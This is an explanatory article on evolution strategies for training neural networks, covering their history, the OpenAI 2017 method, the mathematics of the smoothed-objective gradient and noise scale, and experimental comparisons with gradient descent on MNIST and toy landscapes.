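# Are Evolution Strategies Gradient Estimation or Natural Selection?

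## What is an evolution strategy?

An evolution strategy (ES) is a way of training a neural network by trial and error. A program makes many copies of the network, adds a little random noise to the numbers inside each copy, scores every copy on a task, and then shifts the original network's numbers towards those of the copies that scored well. Researchers in Berlin developed the first evolution strategies in the 1960s with natural selection in mind, and the terms are still biological. The noise is called a mutation, the score is called fitness, and one round of scoring is called a generation.

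The name "evolution strategy" raises a question about safety. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* argues that survival instincts come from natural selection, which AI systems never went through. If drives for survival and power do come from evolution, does a training method called "evolutionary" produce them too?

OpenAI announced the best-known modern version of evolution strategies (ES) in a 2017 blog post, *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning*. The company wrote that ES has "very little to do with biological evolution", arguing that the mathematics has moved too far from the biology for the comparison to help. Whether that is right depends on what happens to the network at each step, and the steps are simple enough to follow by hand.

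### How networks learn

A neural network turns an input into an output by a fixed procedure that uses a long list of numbers, called parameters. A game-playing network might have a million parameters, while large language models have billions. Training searches for parameters that produce good outputs. In a game or robot simulation, good outputs are those that earn a high reward, a single number such as the final score. Papers from the evolutionary tradition call this number fitness.

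Most training follows a gradient, which lists how fast the score changes as each parameter alone increases slightly. The gradient points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes many small steps along a gradient computed from a random sample of the data, because using all the data at every step would take too much computation. It is called "descent" because the score is usually an error to reduce; when the score is a reward, the steps go uphill. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the output, one layer at a time, using the chain rule of calculus.

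Backpropagation needs a differentiable path from the parameters to the score. An Atari game doesn't provide one, because the game's code runs between the network's button press and the points that arrive some time later. Policy-gradient reinforcement learning avoids this problem by having the network output probabilities for its actions. The program samples actions, plays, and adds up the reward. Backpropagation then changes the parameters to make actions that led to a high reward more likely. In REINFORCE, one of the earliest of these algorithms, the total reward of an episode weights the update for every action in it (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). Language models are now trained in much the same way. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard set-up, in which an automatic checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and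 the updates raise the probability of answers that earned a 1.

ES adds randomness to the parameters instead of the actions. OpenAI described reinforcement learning as "guess and check" on actions and ES as "guess and check" on parameters. The program running ES doesn't need information about the game, when points were scored, or how the network's layers are connected. It supplies a million parameters and gets back one number, the total score.

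### From a wind tunnel to Atari

The founding experiment took place in June 1964 at the Technical University of Berlin, where a group of students that included Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel were adjusting a jointed plate in a turbulent air flow. *Evolution strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002) gives their whole method as two rules: they changed all the variables at once, mostly slightly and at random, and they kept the new setting if it was no worse, otherwise going back to the old one. The old setting was the parent, the new one was its only offspring, and whichever was kept became the next parent.

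On the plate, those two rules worked better than two methods from numerical mathematics, one that adjusted a single variable at a time and one that followed a discrete kind of gradient. So the first evolution strategy was an alternative to following a gradient.

In his 1965 diploma thesis, Schwefel found that a search moving in discrete steps could get stuck where all the neighbouring settings were worse, which led the group to adopt continuous variables and Gaussian noise. In his 1971 dissertation, Rechenberg analysed the one-parent method on two test functions and found that progress per step is inversely proportional to the number of variables. This was an early form of the concern, which lasted for decades, that ES could not work on problems with many parameters.

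Schwefel then enlarged the population. In his "plus" version, several parents produce several offspring, and the best of the parents and offspring together become the next parents. In the "comma" version, only offspring can become the next parents, however good the old parents were. Colleagues laughed at this because it can replace a good solution with a worse one. Schwefel had practical reasons for it. The comma version was better at adjusting its own mutation size, and parallel computers could score a whole batch of offspring at once. Beyer and Schwefel compare selection in all these methods to animal or plant breeding, where only individuals with promising properties reproduce.

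Natural evolution strategies, a family of methods first proposed in 2008, made the gradient explicit. In *Natural Evolution Strategies*, Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011) criticized the older methods for lacking a derivation from first principles, even though they worked. They replaced the population of individuals with a probability distribution that has a centre and a spread. The program draws points from the distribution, scores them, estimates which change to the distribution would raise the average score, and makes that change. The "natural" in the name refers to the natural gradient rather than to nature. This version of the gradient does not depend on which parameters are used to describe the distribution.

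*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) uses a simpler method that keeps the cloud but moves only its centre. The noise has the same fixed size in every direction. From here on, "ES" means this version unless otherwise noted. It is one of many evolution strategies, and conclusions about it do not necessarily apply to Rechenberg's or Schwefel's versions.

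The OpenAI team tested ES on two standard sets of problems. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, the networks controlled jointed figures that had to balance, swim, hop or walk. On all six tasks, ES reached the final performance of TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), a strong policy-gradient method. It needed about a third as much simulated experience as TRPO on the swimmer, but nearly eight times as much on the two-legged walker. On a harder task, controlling a three-dimensional humanoid, ES found gaits that the team never saw from TRPO, such as walking sideways or backwards.

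The other test compared ES on 51 Atari games with published results for A3C, a policy-gradient method that had trained for a day. After about an hour on 720 processors, ES did better on 23 games and worse on 28. It used about three times as many frames of play as A3C but about the same amount of neural-network computation, because, unlike A3C, it skips backpropagation. The result was notable because ES was working on networks with hundreds of thousands or millions of parameters. Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) write in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* that most researchers had thought evolution falters above roughly 10,000.

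ES learns only if the noise makes some offspring score better than others, but on some Atari games the noisy networks tended to press one button whatever was on the screen. Salimans and colleagues mostly fixed this by changing how the network rescales its internal signals, and they called the method brittle without such changes. ES is also a poor substitute for backpropagation where backpropagation works. OpenAI found it as much as 1,000 times slower at learning to recognise handwritten digits.

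Speed attracted the most attention. Teaching the simulated humanoid to walk took about 11 hours on one 18-core machine and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. Few training methods speed up so steadily as cores are added, because the machines have to keep exchanging updates. In a policy-gradient run, each machine sends a whole gradient, with one number for every parameter, while an ES worker sends a single number, the reward of the offspring it scored.

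The machines don't need to send each other the noise. Computers generate "random" numbers from a starting value, called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. If every machine has all the seeds beforehand, each can regenerate the others' noise, combine it with the rewards it receives, and compute the same new parent. The humanoid network in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2018) has about 167,000 weights, so each machine would send one reward instead of a gradient of about 167,000 numbers.

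For some years afterwards, ES was used only on networks with at most a few million parameters. Then Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used it to fine-tune all the parameters of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They scored only 30 offspring per update, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more. Hayes and colleagues have since used ES on models with up to 32 billion parameters. The opening question therefore applies to language models, which people worry about, as well as to simulated walkers.

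### The algorithm

The user first chooses three numbers: the population size N, the noise scale σ and the learning rate α, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. For the humanoid, Lehman and colleagues used a noise scale of 0.02. The parent, θ, is the current list of parameters. One update goes as follows.

1. Draw N noise vectors, ε₁ to ε_N. Each has one entry per parameter, and every entry comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
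2. Build N offspring. Offspring number i has the parameters θ + σεᵢ.
3. Run each offspring on the task and record its reward, Fᵢ.
4. Normalise the rewards, in one of the ways described below.
5. Multiply each noise vector by the reward of its offspring, add up the results and divide by Nσ. Move the parent by α times that amount:

   θ_new = θ + α · (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + F_Nε_N) / (Nσ)

6. Discard all the offspring and begin again from the new parent.

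An offspring with a large positive weight moves the parent in the direction of its own noise, and one with a negative weight moves it in the opposite direction, so poor offspring also inform the update. Zhang and colleagues prefer the term "pseudo-offspring" because these copies never reproduce. The program merges them all into a single point, which becomes the new parent. As in Schwefel's comma version, it discards the old parent without checking whether the new one is better.

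Step 4 normalizes the rewards, which changes what the update measures. Qiu and colleagues use z-scores, subtracting the batch's average reward from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Offspring above the average get positive weights, those below it get negative ones, and the scale stays the same across tasks. Salimans and colleagues use ranks, sorting the offspring from worst to best and replacing their rewards with evenly spaced values, for instance from −0.5 to 0.5. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 1,000 become −0.5, −0.17, 0.17 and 0.5, so one extreme reward cannot dominate the update.

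Ranking also means that any change to the reward that keeps the order of the offspring leaves the update unchanged, a property Wierstra and colleagues wanted. However, it discards the size of the differences between rewards. The sum in step 5 estimates the slope of the average reward when it uses raw rewards, but with ranks it estimates something related, which usually points in a similar direction. People who call ES gradient estimation are generally thinking of the raw-reward version, although people who run it on real problems generally normalise the rewards.

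Salimans and colleagues also draw the noise in mirrored pairs, scoring θ + σε and θ − σε together. This makes the estimate steadier.

### One update by hand

In a toy example, the network has a single parameter x, and the reward is −(x − 3)², which reaches its maximum of zero at x = 3. The parent is at x = 1, where the reward is −4. There are two offspring, with noise of +1 and −1, and σ is 0.5.

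| Noise | Offspring | Reward | Reward × noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | −2.25 | −2.25 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −6.25 | +6.25 |

The last column adds up to 4. Dividing by Nσ = 2 × 0.5 = 1 gives an estimated slope of 4, using only the two scores and no differentiation. This matches the true slope, −2(x − 3), at x = 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parent moves to 1.4, where the reward is −2.56.

The match is exact partly because the reward is a parabola and the two draws have a size of exactly 1. Draws of +2 and −2 would have given an estimate of 16, and draws of +0.5 and −0.5 an estimate of 1. Over many draws from the bell curve, the estimates average out to 4, as derived in the next section.

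Without mirrored pairs, the estimate can have the wrong sign. Suppose the two draws are +1 and +0.5. The rewards are −2.25 and about −3.06, and the formula gives an estimate of about −3.8, which moves the parent away from 3. This happens because both raw rewards are negative, so both offspring push the parent backwards, including the better one. Subtracting the average reward first gives the better offspring a positive weight and the worse one a negative weight. The estimate is then about +0.2, which is far too small but has the right sign.

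Normalisation can also hurt. With only two offspring, the z-scores are always +1 and −1, however large or small the gap between the rewards, unless the two tie, in which case there is no signal. For the mirrored pair in the table, z-scores give an estimate of 2, which has the right direction but a meaningless size. Cho and Han (2026) reported this problem in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, using language models that earn a reward only for correct answers. Two-offspring ES collapsed or got worse with z-scores, but improved the models without normalisation.

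Practical runs use more offspring. OpenAI published a short sample program that applies the table's procedure to three parameters, with 50 offspring, z-scores and 300 updates.

A genetic algorithm uses the same kind of noise but treats the scores differently. In the version that Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) ran on Atari games in *Deep Neuroevolution*, the program keeps only the top-scoring networks of each generation. It fills the next generation by repeatedly copying a randomly chosen survivor and adding Gaussian noise to the copy, and it carries the best network over unchanged. In the one-parameter example, a genetic algorithm that kept only the better of the two offspring would discard the one at x = 0.5 and continue from 1.5. ES continues from 1.4, where there was no offspring, and the offspring at 0.5 contributed more to that move than the one at 1.5. The genetic algorithm has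 lineages, in which networks pass their parameters to descendants with small changes, while ES has one parent whose copies leave no descendants. Such and colleagues therefore class ES with the gradient-based methods, alongside policy gradients. Stanley and Clune (2017), writing for the same laboratory at Uber in *Welcoming the Era of Deep Neuroevolution*, count both as neuroevolution but describe only the genetic algorithm as "not gradient-based".

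## How do random perturbations add up to a gradient?

The weighted sum in step 5 tends to point uphill, even though each offspring's noise is random and each returns only a single number, because the sum estimates the slope of a slightly different function, the reward averaged over all the offspring the parent could have. The dispute over whether ES is "just" gradient estimation is largely about how much that average differs from the parent's own reward.

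### The smoothed objective

Write f(θ) for the reward of a network with parameters θ. The smoothed objective is

J(θ) = E[f(θ + σε)],

where ε is a noise vector from the bell curve and E stands for the average over all possible draws. Salimans and colleagues call it a "Gaussian-blurred" version of the reward. Blurring a photograph replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and J does the same to rewards, with σ as the width of the blur.

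The gradient of J, written ∇J, follows in three steps, none of which uses the slope of f.

1. Write the average as an integral over the offspring x = θ + σε. This gives J(θ) = ∫ f(x) p(x − θ) dx, where p is the density of the noise, proportional to exp(−‖x − θ‖²/2σ²). The double bars stand for the length of a vector.
2. Differentiate with respect to θ, which now appears only in the density. The reward at a given point x stays the same when the parent moves, and only the chance of drawing x changes. Differentiating the density multiplies it by (x − θ)/σ².
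3. Put σε back in place of x − θ. The result is

   ∇J(θ) = (1/σ) E[f(θ + σε) ε].

Averaging over N draws instead of all possible draws gives the sum in step 5 of the algorithm. So with raw rewards, ES estimates ∇J with random error but no systematic error, for any σ and N.

REINFORCE rests on the same manoeuvre, applied to the probability of the actions instead of the parameters.

This also lets ES work with a reward that has no useful slope. Suppose the reward is 0 when x is below zero and 1 when x is above it. The slope of f is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist. But J is the chance that an offspring lands above zero, which rises smoothly as the parent moves right, with a slope of about 0.4/σ at the jump. ES can climb that slope as long as the parent is within a few σ of the jump. Further away, the offspring in nearly every batch all score the same, so ES has nothing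 to learn from. On the hopping and swimming tasks, Salimans and colleagues deliberately added jumps by rounding the network's commands to ten levels, because smooth commands could change too little under the noise.

The noise averages to zero, so subtracting a fixed number from every reward leaves ∇J unchanged. Subtracting the parent's own reward gives

∇J(θ) = E[ (f(θ + σε) − f(θ))/σ · ε ],

and mirrored pairs give

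∇J(θ) = E[ (f(θ + σε) − f(θ − σε))/(2σ) · ε ].

The three formulas give the same result on average, but their random errors differ. This is why using raw rewards without mirrored pairs gave a gradient estimate with the wrong sign in the one-parameter example.

### Finite differences in random directions

The last two formulas look like the textbook way of measuring a slope, which is to change the input a little, see how much the output changes, and divide. With many parameters, this method changes them one at a time, so a two-sided estimate for the humanoid's 167,000 weights would take 334,000 episodes per update.

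*An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization* (Spall, 1998) describes a method that needs fewer measurements than changing one parameter at a time. The program moves every parameter at once, each up or down at random, and takes two measurements, however many parameters there are. It then divides the difference between the measurements by each parameter's own change to estimate that parameter's entry in the gradient. Each entry also includes the effects of all the other parameters, but these are as often positive as negative, so they mostly cancel over many steps. Spall reports a simulation in which a network with 412 weights controlled a wastewater plant. After 80 steps the two methods had reached similar accuracy, with 65,920 measurements for the one-at-a-time method and 160 for simultaneous perturbation.

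Salimans and colleagues give "simultaneous perturbation" as another name for the ES estimator, but the two methods are closely related, not identical. Spall's method divides by the random changes, while ES multiplies by them. The results are the same when every change is +1 or −1. With bell-curve noise, some entries fall very near zero, and dividing by them produces enormous values, so Spall's conditions exclude this kind of noise.

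Nesterov's *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (2011), later a joint article with Vladimir Spokoiny, analyses the version with bell-curve noise and multiplication. A convex function is bowl-shaped, so going downhill always leads to the lowest value. Nesterov proves that on such functions the random method usually needs at most d times as many steps as ordinary gradient descent. Each random step takes two measurements, whereas estimating the gradient one coordinate at a time takes at least d + 1, so the total number of measurements guaranteed to be enough is roughly the same for both methods. Spall's d-fold saving holds in the limit of many steps with shrinking step sizes, where the errors have time to cancel.

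ES differs from these methods in the role of the step size. Finite differences measure a slope with a tiny step, and any effect of the step's size is an error, whereas in ES the step size σ is part of the definition of the objective J. *A Scalable Finite Difference Method for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Raisbeck and Lee, 2022) therefore describes ES as an unbiased estimate of ∇J and finite differences as a biased estimate of ∇f. The arithmetic can be nearly identical, and *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues, 2020) proves that the two estimates converge as the number of parameters grows. The proof doesn't establish how far ∇J is from ∇f, because at a large σ both estimates share the same error.

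### Where the two gradients part

A Taylor expansion shows the gap. For small noise,

f(θ + σε) = f(θ) + σ ∇f·ε + (σ²/2) εᵀHε + third-order terms and higher.

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which records how each slope changes as each parameter changes. Now average over the noise. The first-order and third-order terms vanish, because ε and −ε are equally likely. In the second-order term, products of two different noise entries average to 0 and squares average to 1, so only the sum of the diagonal of H survives. That sum is the trace, tr(H). Therefore

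J = f + (σ²/2) tr(H) + terms in σ⁴ and higher,

∇J = ∇f + (σ²/2) ∇tr(H) + terms in σ⁴ and higher.

The trace adds up the curvature along every parameter. It is negative at the top of a hill, and more negative on sharper hills. The extra term in ∇J therefore pushes the parent towards places where the reward curves downward less sharply, even if the parent's own reward is lower there. The push grows with the square of σ.

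On a quadratic function, H is the same everywhere, so the extra terms are zero and the two gradients are equal at any σ. In the one-parameter example, where the reward was −(x − 3)², the smoothed objective is −(x − 3)² − σ². The offspring score σ² less than the parent on average, but the slope is unchanged. The scattered estimates in that example average 4, because a mirrored pair with noise of size z gives an estimate of 4z², and z² averages 1.

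The gradient that ES estimates differs from the original function's gradient only if the curvature changes from place to place, as it does in x³. Smoothing x³ gives x³ + 3σ²x, which has a slope of 3σ² at x = 0, where the original function is flat.

Blurring the reward can change which of two solutions scores better. Suppose a reward with one parameter has two bell-shaped peaks, far enough apart not to overlap. One has height 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and the other has height 0.6 and standard deviation 1. Gaussian blurring with standard deviation σ turns a peak of height h and standard deviation w into another bell-shaped peak, of height h·w/√(w² + σ²).

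| Noise scale σ | Smoothed height, narrow peak | Smoothed height, broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Once σ exceeds about 0.135, the broad peak becomes higher than the narrow one in the smoothed objective, even though the best single network is on the narrow peak. ES may still not find the broad peak, because it climbs from wherever it starts. If it starts beside a narrow peak far from the broad one, it can stay there, since the narrow peak is still a local peak after smoothing.

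With more parameters, the flip can happen at a much smaller σ. If both peaks are round and have the same widths as before in each of 100 directions, the shrinking factor applies 100 times. At σ = 0.05 the narrow peak's smoothed height falls to about 0.00001, while the broad peak's is still 0.53. The flip happens at a σ of about 0.01, and this value falls in proportion to 1/√d as the number of directions, d, grows. If the tall peak is narrow in only one of the 100 directions and as wide as its rival in the rest, the flip stays at 0.135. The effect of a given σ therefore depends on how many directions a peak is narrow in, as well as on how narrow it is.

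Lehman and colleagues ran ES on two-parameter landscapes built to show such effects. In one, the reward rises towards a central peak with a zero-reward hole in place of its top. With σ = 0.16, the parent settled in the middle of the hole, where its own reward was zero, because so many of its offspring landed on the high ground around it. With σ = 0.002, it stopped at the rim, as finite differences did. In another landscape, a strip of zero reward lay across the route uphill. ES with σ = 0.18 crossed the strip, but stayed where it was in a control landscape with nothing on the far side. Finite differences could cross only with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, and with momentum they also moved into the empty region of the control.

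Large noise isn't always an advantage. On a path that narrowed as the reward rose, ES with σ = 0.12 stalled because too many offspring landed outside it. Finite differences followed the same path to the end. Lehman and colleagues conclude that no setting is best everywhere.

### How closely the estimate points uphill

Even if J and f had the same gradient, ES would still have to estimate it from a limited number of offspring. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient measures how good the estimate is. It is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

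Suppose the reward near the parent is linear with gradient g, and the program subtracts the parent's reward from each score. An offspring with noise vector ε then contributes (g·ε)ε to the average. Bell-curve noise is equally likely to point in any direction, so we can choose the axes so that g lies along the first one. If we also set the length of g to 1, the contribution becomes ε₁ε, the noise vector multiplied by its own first entry.

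Along the first axis that is ε₁², which averages 1, so the estimate there comes out close to the true value. Along any other axis it is the product of two independent entries, which averages 0 but has a typical size of 1. Averaging N such products reduces the error to about 1/√N. There are d − 1 of these sideways errors, and by Pythagoras they combine into an error of length √((d − 1)/N). The cosine is the part along g divided by the whole length:

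alignment ≈ 1/√(1 + d/N) = √(N/(N + d)).

Here N counts independent noise directions, so mirrored pairs use two offspring for each. Other calculations agree. Nesterov proves that a single estimate has a squared length at most d + 4 times that of the true gradient. In *Guided evolutionary strategies*, Maheswaranathan, Metz and colleagues (2019) derive a variance that works out to d + 1 times the squared length of the true gradient for one mirrored pair and is inversely proportional to the number of pairs.

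For the humanoid network, 10,000 noise directions would give an alignment of about 0.24. Qiu and colleagues used 30 offspring on a language model with 8 billion parameters. The formula gives an alignment of 0.00006 for that case, which means the estimate is almost exactly at right angles to the gradient.

How much the sideways movement matters depends on how it affects the reward. On a hill that curves equally in every direction, it does a lot of harm. One gradient step of the right size reaches the top, while an ES step with the best possible learning rate removes only a fraction N/(N + d + 1) of the squared distance to the top, which is close to the square of the alignment. With 30 offspring and 8 billion parameters, that fraction is about one part in 270 million. If fine-tuning a language model were like climbing such a hill, ES with 30 offspring would have failed. But it worked, so most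 of the sideways movement is presumably in directions that hardly affect the reward.

Salimans and colleagues give a simple case in which adding parameters does not slow ES. If a linear model receives every input twice, it has twice as many parameters, and the formula gives a lower alignment. But once the noise and learning rate are scaled to match, ES makes exactly the same progress, because half of the movement only shifts weight between the two copies of an input. They argue that performance depends on the difficulty of the problem, its "intrinsic dimension", rather than the number of parameters, and they got slightly better Atari results from larger networks than from smaller ones.

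*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) applies the same formula to policy-gradient estimates, modeling their squared cosine as c²/(1 + ν/B), where B is the number of episodes averaged, ν is the noise of a single estimate relative to its mean, and c is the cosine that would remain with unlimited episodes. For ES on a straight slope, ν is about d and c is 1. On a curved reward, c is the cosine between ∇J and ∇f, and adding offspring can't improve it.

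For a simple policy-gradient method, Salimans and colleagues show that the noise grows nearly in proportion to the number of actions in an episode. The noise of ES doesn't depend on episode length. They checked this on the game Pong by letting the network act on every frame, or every second, third or fourth frame. ES learned about equally fast each time, converging in around 100 updates. With ES, the difficulty therefore grows with the number of parameters that matter instead of the length of the task.

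Its other remedy is a larger population, which is hard to run efficiently on graphics processors when every offspring has its own full set of noise. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more efficient method called EGGROLL. For a layer whose weights form a matrix with m rows and n columns, EGGROLL multiplies two thin random matrices together, which takes as few as m + n random numbers instead of mn. The processor can then do the main calculation for all the offspring together and add a small correction for each. The restricted form of each noise matrix doesn't carry over to the sum over the population. For models with a billion parameters and large populations, training ran about a hundred times faster than with ordinary ES.

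This made it possible to use 1,048,576 offspring per update to train a small language model from scratch, with all its weights stored as 8-bit integers. The model reached a prediction error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation and SGD with the same amount of data per step. However, training it took about 180 times as much processor time. A population of two did far worse on the same data. Training a language model from scratch evidently requires a much better gradient estimate than fine-tuning one that already works.

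### The length of the noise

With many parameters, the offspring form a thin shell around the parent, whereas in two dimensions they form a cloud that is densest around it. The squared length of ε is the sum of d squared entries, each averaging 1, so it averages d. The entries fluctuate independently and their fluctuations largely cancel, so the length stays very close to √d. Every offspring therefore lies at almost the same distance from the parent, σ√d. Raisbeck and colleagues calculate that, as d grows, the standard deviation of this distance settles at about 0.7σ while the distance itself keeps growing.

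For the humanoid, with σ = 0.02, each weight typically changes by about 0.02, but the network as a whole moves a distance of 8.2, give or take 0.014. Every offspring is therefore much farther from the parent than the change in a single weight suggests.

But along any one direction chosen in advance, the noise has a standard deviation of only σ, regardless of the number of parameters. The relevant distance is therefore σ if the reward depends on a handful of directions, and σ√d if it depends on all d of them. This is the only difference between the two versions of the 100-parameter example.

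### A threshold for the noise scale

Sarkar and colleagues ask how quickly σ must shrink, as networks grow, for the ES update to become an ordinary gradient. Their theorem assumes that the reward is smooth within some fixed distance of the parent. Further out, the reward may jump, but it must grow no faster than a power of the distance. The theorem also assumes that the lengths of the parent and gradient vectors don't increase with d. Under these conditions, if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, ∇J converges to ∇f. The shell of offspring has radius σ√d, which shrinks to zero, so nearly all the offspring land close enough to the parent that the reward is nearly linear.

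To see what happens otherwise, they work out the update exactly for cubic functions, and find three regimes.

| How σ shrinks as d grows | Distance to the offspring, σ√d | What happens to the ES update |
|---|---|---|
| Faster than 1/√d | Goes to zero | Converges to ∇f |
| In proportion to 1/√d | Stays constant | Can keep third-derivative and higher odd terms |
| More slowly than 1/√d | Grows without limit | Grows without limit for some smooth functions |

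For a cubic, the gap between the gradients is exactly the term (σ²/2)∇tr(H) from the expansion, and Sarkar and colleagues give its size as σ²d. The gap reaches that size only if the function's curvature changes along a large share of all d directions together. If the cubic part involves only ten parameters, the gap stays on the order of 10σ², however many other parameters the network has. A network whose reward depends on few directions may therefore avoid the third regime. Sarkar and colleagues also note that tuning the step size usually compensates for the scale of the update. This tuning doesn't correct the update's direction, which in the third regime can come mostly from the third derivatives.

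The threshold can't be applied to a single network, because the theorem is about how σ changes over a sequence of ever larger networks. For example, the humanoid's network has 167,000 weights, so 1/√d is about 0.0024. Its σ of 0.02 is eight times larger, which seems to put it in the third regime. But 0.02 also equals 8.2/√d, which would belong to the second regime, and 3,340/d, which would belong to the first. Multiplying every weight by ten and adjusting the network to compensate also changes which σ counts as small, without changing what the network does.

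For a particular network, an inequality with explicit constants is more useful. If L is the maximum rate at which the curvature changes with distance, the gap between ∇J and ∇f is at most σ²dL/2, or about 33L for the humanoid settings. This bound guarantees that the two gradients are close only if L is well below a thirtieth of the gradient's length, which has to be measured. A check that takes less computation is to estimate the gradient at the same parent with σ and with σ/2, using enough offspring to average out the random error, and see whether the direction changes.

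In most tasks, the reward varies partly by chance, and the formula divides that variation by σ, so a very small σ makes the gradient estimate noisy. Maheswaranathan and colleagues note that a larger σ reduces this noise, while a smaller one reduces the error from third-order and higher terms.

If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, and answers are scored only as right or wrong, a tiny change in its parameters usually leaves every answer, and so the reward, unchanged. The true gradient is then zero almost everywhere, and when σ is below the threshold, the ES update converges to zero too. ES can learn from such a reward only if its noise is large enough to change some of the answers, in which case it follows the slope of J where f has none. If the model instead samples its answers at random, its expected reward can vary smoothly with its parameters, which gives f a slope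 to follow.

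## Do evolution strategies and gradient descent find the same solutions in small networks?

At a small enough σ, ES should follow the same gradient as backpropagation, with more random error. Researchers can check this by running both methods on a task where backpropagation works. In 2017, Uber's AI laboratory produced two companion papers on the relationship. Zhang and colleagues used small noise and found that ES behaved almost exactly like SGD with added randomness. Lehman and colleagues used larger noise and found that ES arrived at networks with unusual properties. Raisbeck and colleagues replied in 2020 with a proof that ES and finite differences become equivalent in large networks. All three results can be true, because they concern different values of σ and different meanings of "finite differences".

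### Handwritten digits

MNIST is a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, which a network has to sort into ten classes. Backpropagation gives the exact gradient for any batch of these images, so the ES estimate can be checked against it. Zhang and colleagues used ES to train a network with 3,274,634 parameters, with σ = 0.002 and 10,000 offspring per update. At each update, they scored all the offspring on the same 50 images and moved the parent by the ES estimate alone. They also computed the exact gradient for those images for comparison.

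The correlation between the two averaged 3.9% and hardly changed over 2,000 updates. (For vectors with millions of entries, this correlation is practically the same as the cosine used earlier.) The ES network still reached 96.99% accuracy on test images, against 98.69% for SGD after the same number of updates. Zhang and colleagues were struck by how close these accuracies are, although the ES network made more than twice as many mistakes.

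The alignment formula predicts these figures closely if the noise came in mirrored pairs, so that 10,000 offspring supply 5,000 independent directions.

| | Measured | Formula, mirrored pairs | Formula, unpaired noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with 10,000 offspring | 3.9% | 3.9% | 5.5% |
| Offspring needed for 20% correlation | 274,000 | 273,000 | 136,000 |

For the bottom row, Zhang and colleagues kept adding offspring around one fixed parent and recomputed the estimate after every thousand. They don't mention using paired noise, but they probably did, since Salimans and colleagues always used it and both measurements are consistent with it. The steady correlation also suggests pairing. With unpaired noise and raw rewards, the size of the loss itself would have added to the error, and the correlation would probably have drifted as the loss fell.

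The formula assumes that reward changes linearly near the parent. If the gradient of the smoothed objective had pointed in a noticeably different direction from the ordinary gradient, the measured correlation would have been lower than predicted. So at σ = 0.002 on this task, ES was estimating the ordinary gradient, and nearly all of its error was random.

A correlation of 3.9% means that the sideways error in each update is about 26 times as long as the part along the gradient. Training still works because the errors point in a new direction each time, while the useful parts add up. If the gradient kept the same direction for 2,000 updates and each useful part were 1 unit long, the useful parts would total 2,000 units and the errors about 26 × √2,000, or roughly 1,150. The cosine between the total update and the gradient would then be 0.87. A real gradient turns during training, which lowers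 this figure, but the useful parts still add up faster than the errors.

SGD's gradient is noisy too. Gradients from two random batches of 50 images correlated only 39%. If their errors are independent, each one correlates about 62% (the square root of 39%) with the gradient for the full data set. The ES estimate correlated 3.9% with the gradient for a single batch, so its correlation with the full gradient would be about 2.4% (3.9% × 62%).

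If ES at small σ is only a gradient with random error, then adding random error to an exact gradient should reproduce its behavior. Zhang and colleagues built such a proxy by computing the exact gradient with backpropagation at each update and adding a random vector, scaled so that the sum correlated with the exact gradient as strongly as the ES estimate did. On the same sequence of batches, the proxy's accuracy curve nearly matched the ES curve, including the small ups and downs. The two runs had different random noise, so those ups and downs must have come from the shared batches.

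The proxy needs no offspring, which made long runs practical. Over 20 runs of 40,000 updates each, plain SGD averaged 99.11% accuracy, the proxy with 20% correlation 98.99%, and the proxy with 4% correlation 98.39%. Zhang and colleagues treat 20% correlation as the point where ES matches SGD. The 0.12-point gap at that level is tiny, but larger than chance would explain across 20 runs.

Real ES runs also improved when the gradient estimate did. When each offspring was scored on its own random images, each update used far more of the data, and accuracy after 2,000 updates rose from 96.99% to 97.44%. On a smaller network with 28,938 parameters, ES stalled at around 98.7% with 10,000 offspring but reached 99% with 50,000, which Zhang and colleagues believed no evolutionary method had done before.

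This is good evidence about how ES learns when σ is small, but weaker evidence about which solutions it finds. Zhang and colleagues compared learning curves instead of the trained networks, and two networks can have the same accuracy with very different weights. They also warned against extending the result to large σ. Tiny noise works well on MNIST because its scoring has no randomness. Tasks with noisy rewards need a larger σ, and they wrote that ES diverges from finite differences when σ is larger.

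### Networks that tolerate noise

Lehman and colleagues reasoned from the smoothed objective that ES with a large σ should find parameters that tolerate noise, a property they call robustness. ES raises the average reward of the offspring, so a parent with a high reward is still a poor solution if most of its noisy copies fail.

Their two-parameter landscapes show when this matters. On the Donut, a peak with a hole in place of its top, ES with an intermediate σ of 0.04 stayed just far enough from the rim for the edge of its cloud of offspring to miss the hole. ES with large noise crossed a strip of zero reward on the Gradient Gap, but large noise was a handicap on the Narrowing Path.

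The remaining landscape, Fleeting Peaks, has a row of small local peaks on the way to the highest one. At σ = 0.16, ES passed over the small peaks because each contributed little to the average. At σ = 0.048, it stopped on each peak before jumping to the next, and got stuck on the last small one. At σ = 0.002, both ES and finite differences with tiny steps stayed on the first peak.

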